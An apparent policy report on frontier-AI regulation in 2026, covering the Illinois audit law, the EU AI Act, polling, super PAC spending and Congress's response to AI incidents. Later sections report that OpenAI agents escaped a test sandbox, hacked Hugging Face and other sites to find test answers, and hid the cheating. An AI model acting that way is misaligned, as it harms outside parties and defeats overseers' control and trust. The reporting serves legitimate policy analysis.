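CSIS lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois, but Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* gives 72 hours. The information on Illinois fines comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

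Audit requirements had failed in California and New York within the previous year, and RAND's panel had rated mandatory audits among the least promising measures. Several factors probably explain why an audit requirement succeeded in Illinois, though no source establishes which mattered most.

The Illinois audits are a transparency measure, milder than the audits in SB 1047. An auditor under SB 1047 would have checked whether a developer had met the state's standard of reasonable care, including the duty not to release a dangerous model. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that an Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed standards it wrote itself. A company with a weak framework can pass easily, and a company that fails does not automatically have to withdraw its model.

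Particle News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, publicly supported Illinois SB 315, while trade groups criticised it. Both companies already had to publish frameworks under the California law, so an audit of the same document added less work than a new set of rules would have. A company that keeps its promises may also want an auditor to expose rivals that don't. With the developers' support, the bill passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to Anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*.

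Location may also have helped. Newsom began the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Illinois has no frontier developer's headquarters to lose, and its market is large enough that developers are unlikely to leave. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). In California and New York, the strongest provisions were removed late in the process, when the governor's signature was at stake, whereas Pritzker had said publicly that he would sign the Illinois bill.

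Finally, legislators voted in May 2026, a month after Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. The long delay before the first audit also gave everyone time to prepare, though it gives Congress time to override the law before any audit takes place.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population but needed a fourth government to block the law in the Council. In December,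 the negotiators agreed to keep binding duties, with the strictest applying only to the most powerful models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to evaluate the models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, and protect the models from theft. The threshold is a tenth of California's. The European Commission can also apply these duties to smaller models, which partly addresses Newsom's complaint about size. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

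The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. None of the three American state laws has an equivalent. Experts told CSIS that SB 1047 went much further than the AI Act. In some ways it did, since it covered cloud companies and required shutdown capability, but it never took effect. The EU's example shows that a legislature can pass a strong rule for frontier models without a disaster, at least if the rule is a small part of a much larger law and leaves the details until later.

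The details are in a code of practice that developers may sign to show that they comply. The code includes independent evaluation of the riskiest models, although companies objected that the act did not require it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired one of the drafting groups, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final version lets a company skip outside evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

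In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the digital omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The main duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, so the omnibus weakened the act mostly in areas that have little to do with frontier AI safety.

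### Colorado and federal preemption

Colorado's experience was similar but more drastic. Its 2024 law required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the effects of their systems. Legislators first postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they repealed it and passed a narrower law that mainly requires notices and explanations. The original law did not concern catastrophic risk, but its repeal shows why the middle term in the formula for expected risk reduction matters, since a strict law can pass and still have no effect.

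Colorado also faced federal pressure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters then failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name, set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI rules.

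An executive order can't normally repeal a state law, so its effect depends on lawsuits, money and intimidation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law five months later. The order seems not to have stopped states from passing frontier safety laws, although it may have discouraged some legislators from introducing bills.

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a light national framework that would override state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. CSIS notes that the draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years and impose duties modelled on those laws. If Congress copied California's version of those duties, preemption would end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.

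### Did dilution remove the most useful parts?

One reading is that legislators removed the provisions that would have reduced risk most. The bans on releasing dangerous models, liability, and audits against an outside standard constrain a developer that would rather take the risk, while a publication rule mostly constrains one that cares about its reputation. CSIS points out that Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos, but no authority could have compelled it to, and another company might have decided differently. The frameworks that the laws now require companies to publish and follow are also weak, judging by SaferAI's grades.

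The other reading is that much of what was removed had little value. Uniform pricing for computing power had nothing to do with preventing catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the checks on cloud customers duplicated federal rules, and that detailed standards could lock companies into poor practices while the science was still changing. The shutdown clause covered only copies that a developer controlled, which it could presumably turn off anyway, and not stolen models or ones released for anyone to download. Wiener and Hochul may also have saved bills that would otherwise have died, and an enacted transparency law reduces risk more than a stricter bill that is vetoed.

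Both readings are partly right, but about different stages. The August 2024 amendments removed several provisions of doubtful value, but they also removed a more valuable one, the power to sue over negligence before harm was imminent. The 2025 cuts are harder to defend on those grounds. Newsom's own experts recommended independent assessment, and most of the specialists in the 2024 survey thought that audits before release would be effective, yet California and New York dropped audits. If legislators had been removing only ineffective provisions, audits would have been among the last they cut. The evidence for the stronger reading is also limited, because no survey had experts compare SB 1047's release ban with the disclosure rules that replaced it.

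The strictness of the provisions explains most of the cuts but not all. Whistleblower protection is a transparency measure that imposes little burden, and CSIS says it is widely regarded as highly effective, but New York dropped it while Illinois strengthened it.

The drafts show what changed but seldom why, and they omit proposals that sponsors never wrote down because they expected them to fail. More importantly, no catastrophe has tested any of these laws, so nobody knows whether SB 1047 would have prevented one or whether SB 53 will. Years without a disaster would be poor evidence that the milder laws are enough, since such disasters might be rare without any law. Incident reports will be more informative at first. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of them in 2027, though it will leave out any theft of model weights that has not yet hurt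 anyone, unless the developer chooses to report it.

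## Public opinion, lobbying and elections

American legislators were weakening their AI bills while most of the public wanted stricter rules. This was partly because a developer has far more at stake in a licensing bill than any single voter does. Another reason, the polls and elections of 2026 suggest, is that very few of the people who wanted regulation chose a candidate because of it.

### What most Americans want

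The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

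Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found even wider agreement the same week, with 91% saying it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" was favoured by 86% and opposed by 9%. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. The poll covered 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

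These figures are weaker evidence of support for strict measures than they look. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety framework to a licence, so someone who wanted them might be satisfied with California's SB 53. The question about safety standards is more specific and includes a drawback, slower development, but that is hardly a drawback to the majority who already think AI is moving too fast. Pollsters could test support more rigorously by asking whether respondents would give up something they value, such as cheaper services or a lead over China.

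In separate Quinnipiac questions, 81% of respondents put safety ahead of innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people would choose between safety and staying ahead of China. A survey experiment could test this by mentioning China to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and comparing the two halves' support for the same rule.

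Support also falls when people have to choose a regulator. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to do so, and only 33% picked a new federal agency, while 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more people support regulation than support any particular regulator.

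The general unease about AI doesn't depend on how pollsters phrase the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026, Our World in Data) compares five surveys with randomly recruited samples. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up to take, because they can be badly wrong. In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the margin depended on the options offered. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. The margin was smaller in Quinnipiac's March poll, where 55% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives and 34% said it would do more good.

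### Support without priority

AI has had low salience, meaning that it has mattered little to people compared with other issues. In its *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), Echelon Insights asked voters to name the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country. In *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts what Congress's top priority should be. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes. Its founder described the results at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

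| Survey | Question | Chose AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May 2026 | Top priority for Congress | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Biggest issue | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Biggest or second-biggest issue | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Among the top five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% | Inflation and the cost of living, 61% |
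| Cygnal, November 2026 | What drove the vote | 1% | AI came last |

If 1% of voters decided on AI alone, and they split as the public did on independent safety standards (86% to 9%), a rough calculation gives a candidate who supported the standards a gain of 0.77 percentage points over an opponent who opposed them. If 10% of voters decided on AI, the gain would be 7.7 points, enough to win many close races. Neither candidate would gain anything if both supported the standards, so a popular position on AI helps a candidate most when the opponent refuses to adopt it.

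Other questions make AI look more important to voters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, and the headline figure in EPIC's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026) is much higher than Cygnal's. These results can all be true, since a voter may prefer a candidate who would regulate AI, and even take AI into account, but still vote on the cost of living.

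Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, thinks issue polls understate AI's importance. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) argues that once AI affects people's lives, they stop calling the issue "AI" and describe it as a matter of jobs, inequality or the power of technology companies. Leicht is probably right that polls miss some concern about AI for this reason. But a legislator who responds to that concern may pass a law on layoffs or electricity bills, which would do little about the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

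People who want AI regulated also disagree about the problem. When Navigator Research asked people for their two main concerns, 44% chose safety and security, a category that ranged from scams to threats to humanity. Economic harm was chosen by 35%, as was damage to society, such as fake content. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. A bill on frontier models addresses only some of the concerns held by the majority who want regulation.

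Priorities changed much faster than opinions in 2026. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52%. In Navigator Research's surveys, support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66%. Over the same period, the share who put AI among their top five priorities rose from 7% to 21%, with most of the increase after August. In Kingdon's terms, most Americans already saw AI as a worrying condition, and more of them began to treat it as a problem for the government. By November, it had still not become a reason to vote for one candidate over another.

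Neither party had clearly won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more, but 39% trusted neither. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party's AI policies. The Democrats' lead was larger in Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters, at 42% to 29%, perhaps partly because Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered that answer.

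Before the midterms, Leicht argued that Democrats in Congress could probably get any AI law on better terms after the election, take more of the credit, and meanwhile campaign against Republicans' closeness to the technology industry. He therefore expected deadlock until November, even though AI was becoming a more prominent issue. On this account, rising public concern can delay a law for as long as one party expects to be stronger later.

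### What officials think

Public officials have not opposed regulation much more than the public has. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%.

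Across both years, 72% of officials supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use were safe, robust and fair, but only 52% supported audits of hiring systems for bias. As in the public polls, support was higher for the general aim than for a specific duty. Democratic and Republican officials expected fairly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what the government should do, so evidence about the risks alone might not bring the parties together. About half the officials (52%) did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. The survey is now dated, and its respondents could not vote on state or federal bills.

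Congressional staff seem to have read the salience figures accurately. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of those surveyed, 93% named inflation and 6% named AI or data centres. An aide who doesn't expect AI to be a top issue for voters has little reason to tell a legislator that blocking an AI bill will lose votes.

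### Money on both sides

When voters pay little attention to an issue, organised groups have more influence over it. Direct lobbying by AI developers started small and grew quickly. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which has many more interests to protect, spent more than $24 million in 2024. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million two years earlier. The Meta and Brussels totals cover every subject from privacy to competition, so they don't show how much was spent on weakening rules for frontier models.

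Election spending was on a larger scale. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two former members of Congress founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. Both figures are early commitments or donations, not campaign totals.

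The industry is divided in its political spending, which complicates Olson's picture of a few companies with a common interest in blocking regulation. Anthropic, a leading developer, paid for a campaign in favour of rules that would bind it, but the side that opposed regulation started with about five times as much as Anthropic gave.

A super PAC can influence legislators without winning many elections. If it spends heavily against one sponsor of an AI bill, others may decide not to risk sponsoring the next one. The super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress in a crowded Democratic primary in Manhattan. Some of the ads against him concerned his past work for the data company Palantir and its contracts with immigration authorities. Leicht thought the group had given Bores a lot of free publicity by publicly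 naming him. He still expected Bores to lose, because most candidates in a large field do, and warned that the super PAC would then appear to have won, whether or not it had caused the loss.

That race is a poor test of opinion on AI regulation, whatever its result. The candidate could lose because of the number of rivals or an advertisement about immigration, or win because of the publicity. The effect on other legislators may depend more on what they think caused the result than on what actually caused it.

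### What the November results show

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described the midterms of 3 November as the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped them, while well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the candidate in South Carolina who was their biggest bet of the general election, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

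Public First had spent the campaign opposing those efforts, and the results do not fully support its conclusion. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters. WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about four in ten wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to President Trump. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. Republicans were likely to do badly in close races with or without AI money.

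Judging the effect of the money would require comparing candidates who received support with similar candidates who did not. Suppose Republicans lost 70% of close races. If a super PAC backed ten Republicans in such races and its advertising had no effect, about seven would be expected to lose. If only six lost, the advertising might have helped. The losses show that the money could not protect candidates from a strong national swing, which may make legislators less afraid of such spending.

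The super PACs may have drawn a similar lesson before election day. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that they were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

Local ballot contests on data centres are better evidence of what voters wanted than congressional elections, because each concerned a single issue. Mills reports that the side seeking to limit data centre development won 40 of 41 such contests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed having a data centre built in their community. Salience hardly matters in a ballot measure, since a voter who ranks data centres twentieth among their concerns can still vote against them without giving up anything on the other nineteen, whereas in an election for Congress the same voter has one choice to cover all twenty.

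The 41 places were not a random sample, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. The votes also concerned electricity prices and land use more than AI safety. When a town refuses a data centre, the company usually builds it elsewhere, so frontier developers lose little computing power unless many towns refuse. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was "less and less in their control" rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. Unlike a frontier model, a data centre gives such people something nearby to oppose.

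Cygnal's survey fits this reading. AI came last among the reasons for respondents' votes, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A new majority therefore had public support for acting on AI but little pressure to choose a strict measure over a mild one.

### What the developers asked for

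Developers had already proposed their own version of federal regulation before the election. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, asks Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks, assess severe risks, protect whistleblowers and hire an independent auditor every year. They would also have to secure the weights of unreleased models and report any unauthorised access to sensitive weights. This reporting rule is stricter than the one in SB 53, which applies only if the access results in death or injury.

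OpenAI's blueprint would also require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that already tests models by agreement with developers, would evaluate them and recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The evaluation could delay a release only for a limited period. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The 1938 drug act had a similar default, but the FDA could refuse an application before the deadline.

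In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, though states could still legislate on matters such as children's safety and electricity. The blueprint would preserve the main advance in the Illinois law by including annual audits. OpenAI wants compulsory evaluations to begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. If preemption took effect before then, states could no longer pass stricter rules on these risks, and the federal evaluations would not yet have started.

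Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation, where a regulator must certify a new type of airliner before it enters passenger service and can ground the type later. An AI rule that gave a regulator both powers would be a form of licensing, while one that required only the tests would be close to OpenAI's proposal.

Critics often apply Stigler's argument to AI, saying that large developers ask for regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Parts of the OpenAI blueprint would clearly help established American companies. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had been through a recognised safety evaluation, and OpenAI already has a relationship with the office that would set the standards. The blueprint also asks for tighter export controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese rivals. Fixed costs favour large firms too. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take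 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million but only 0.01% from one earning $50 billion.

OpenAI replies that the rules should apply only to the most capable systems, avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, and not lock "today's industry structure into law". The state laws partly support this, since their main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and even the 1% in the example is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A rule can also benefit an established company and still reduce risk. Drug companies came to value FDA approval for commercial reasons, which helped the approval system last.

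The blueprint's limits on government power are more concerning than its effect on start-ups. It accepts nearly every duty that the three states had already imposed or that leading developers had publicly supported, but it rules out the power to block a release, which SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have made enforceable in court. Its detailed text also gives Congress something ready to adopt. Under Kingdon's theory, that is a considerable advantage when most voters want action and few are watching which kind they get.

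## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response in Washington

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and around the time Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act. Congress therefore had detailed proposals to work from when the year's most serious AI incident became public seven weeks later. According to Kingdon's theory, the chance that one would become law then depended on whether congressional leaders and the president wanted any law, while Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests it depended on whether AI's image as a source of growth and national strength had already begun to weaken.

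### A breach, a bill and a petition

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion and told law enforcement about it days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The breach was a warning shot because it did limited immediate damage, but a leading developer had lost control of its models without noticing.

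Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents it as a response to the hack. Lieu and Moran probably had much of the bill ready, because two days is very little time to write one.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier development deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They were most concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

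This request was milder than the talk of a slowdown suggested, because the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later. In effect they were asking for diplomacy and the kind of research that Scher and Thiergart reviewed, so even a member of Congress who agreed with all of it had no provision to vote for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording.

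The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, which Axios compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Each developer would most like to keep going while its rivals slow down, and would least like the reverse. It therefore does better by racing whatever its rivals do, even if all the developers would prefer a general slowdown to a general race. A binding rule changes this by removing the option to race, while a voluntary promise changes it only if the companies can check that the others are keeping it.

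### Six quiet weeks

Congress did little about the breach in August. Senator Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan each called for hearings, and 20 House members signed a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson for them. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a congressional aide who said the requests had vanished "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until 14 September, and the House had only one working week left before the election. Members also had a budget bill, the war with Iran and their own campaigns to deal with.

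On 3 September the five lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier developers to establish immediately a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. They did not see this as a substitute for government action, but they expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act. These five legislators had passed more frontier AI legislation than anyone else in the country, so their appeal to the companies suggests they expected very little from Congress in the short run.

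A day later, Reuters reported an earlier incident in which OpenAI models hacked into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without making it public.

Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires the public and policymakers to learn of it at the same time. An oil spill or a school shooting usually meets that condition on its own. But the developer may be the only one who knows about an AI incident, so it can influence whether and when a policy window opens. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that later held a hearing on the breach, worried that companies might never report many such incidents. OpenAI's Dean Ball told Axios (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*) that the company did not yet have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents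 and that he wanted it to have one. A strong reporting rule would therefore inform regulators and also make it harder for a company to keep the next serious incident out of politics.

### A resignation and two replies

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI systems that improve themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he believed his company was trying its best.

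Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) notes that lawmakers seemed to be reacting partly to Coxon. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) dates a series of new bipartisan efforts to the week after AI company employees spoke out.

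By then the breach had been public for seven weeks. Hawley acted while the Senate was still in recess, so the congressional calendar doesn't explain the delay. The report about the German website and the release of a more capable OpenAI model the previous week probably helped prompt him to act. But the sequence resembles 1962, when Congress paid little attention to the evidence on thalidomide until a newspaper published the story of one official who had resisted the drug.

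Opponents answered within days. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Johnson was more measured, saying on 15 September that the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wished, but that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China".

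Senators from both parties raised the same concern at the hearing that followed. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, saw a risk in slowing down alone. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. Gallego's point is plausible, but it concerns what China would allow inside its borders, not how fast Chinese developers would advance. Johnson's argument applies mainly to a halt. Requiring American developers to test models, report incidents or keep the ability to switch systems off would delay them far less, and only one of the bills before Congress would have imposed a moratorium.

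### The White House Accord

Johnson also said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. This led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A developer should have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they act as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. It should have an internal team to check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor to assess them again. Finally, an independent committee of its board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly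 to set common standards. They also accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but the accord created no legal duties.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Vice President Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

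Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on the breach the next day, after the White House had announced its response. Altman had declined an invitation to appear. Chris Painter of METR, which had investigated the incident, testified that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on the test. "These are our warning shots," said Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. The law professor Paul Ohm said that courts could apply existing negligence and product-liability law, but that criminal laws often require proof of human intent. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley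 favoured making companies pay for the damage their systems cause.

Liu also reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI in a California court the day before the hearing. The group sought an order prohibiting the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, but no money. If it won, the court would restrict OpenAI under an existing computer-access law, without new legislation.

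The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the president's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the schedule. By 31 December each company would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

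Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, defended this approach in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). He argued that a law based on current knowledge could soon be out of date, and that outside audits and direct reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. The first argument is weaker against a law that lets an agency update the rules. The second has some force, because a company that falsely tells investors it has passed an audit may be committing fraud. But securities law punishes misleading statements, so a company that honestly admitted to weak controls could continue operating.

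The accord most resembles the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the utilities' own watchdog, but that institute was backed by a licensing agency that could shut down a plant. No such agency oversaw the AI companies, although the federal government had recently shown it could delay their models by other means.

### Six federal bills

Meanwhile, members of Congress had proposed almost every kind of measure. The table lists the bills roughly from mildest to strictest and gives the status of each in mid-September, shortly before the House left to campaign.

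| Sponsors | Main provision | Who could hold back a model | Progress by mid-September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Published safety frameworks, and preemption of state laws on AI development for three years | Nobody | Introduced in the House |
| Thune and Klobuchar | Not public | Not known | Text unreleased; a similar bill had passed committee in the previous Congress |
| Kennedy | A kill switch that companies control | The developer | Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent |
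| Hawley and Blumenthal | Testing by the Energy Department, including for loss of control | The government, if a developer refuses to take part | The sponsors had asked leaders for a vote |
| Lieu and Moran | The ability to shut a model down, and government power to order it | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a regulator sets safety rules | The law itself | Announced in early September |

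None of the six had become law by early December. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had a critical mass of support, and that Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch even at the height of the alarm. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was writing a bill but did not know whether it would gain any support.

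The milder bills were not well ahead of the stricter ones, which suggests that strictness was not the main obstacle. The Obernolte–Trahan bill required little of developers beyond what the states already required. Some Democrats and safety advocates objected to its preemption clause, much as preemption had divided supporters of the oil-spill bill for 14 years. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak, while Republicans wanted industry to help set any standard. A mild bill can therefore fail because people who want a strict one vote against it.

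Kennedy's bill shows how limited the prospects for legislation were. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it. He planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate but allows any one senator to block the bill. Even if it had passed, companies would have kept control of the switch, and the government could not have ordered them to use it.

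The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is harder to rank by strictness. Its tests would produce information, but the text introduced in 2025 also prohibits developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in the testing programme. Hawley described the bill as a way to put "a little more process" around testing that the administration was already doing informally. That is an unusually easy argument to make for a binding rule, since the president would be accepting a duty to do what his officials already do by choice.

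### Which stream was missing

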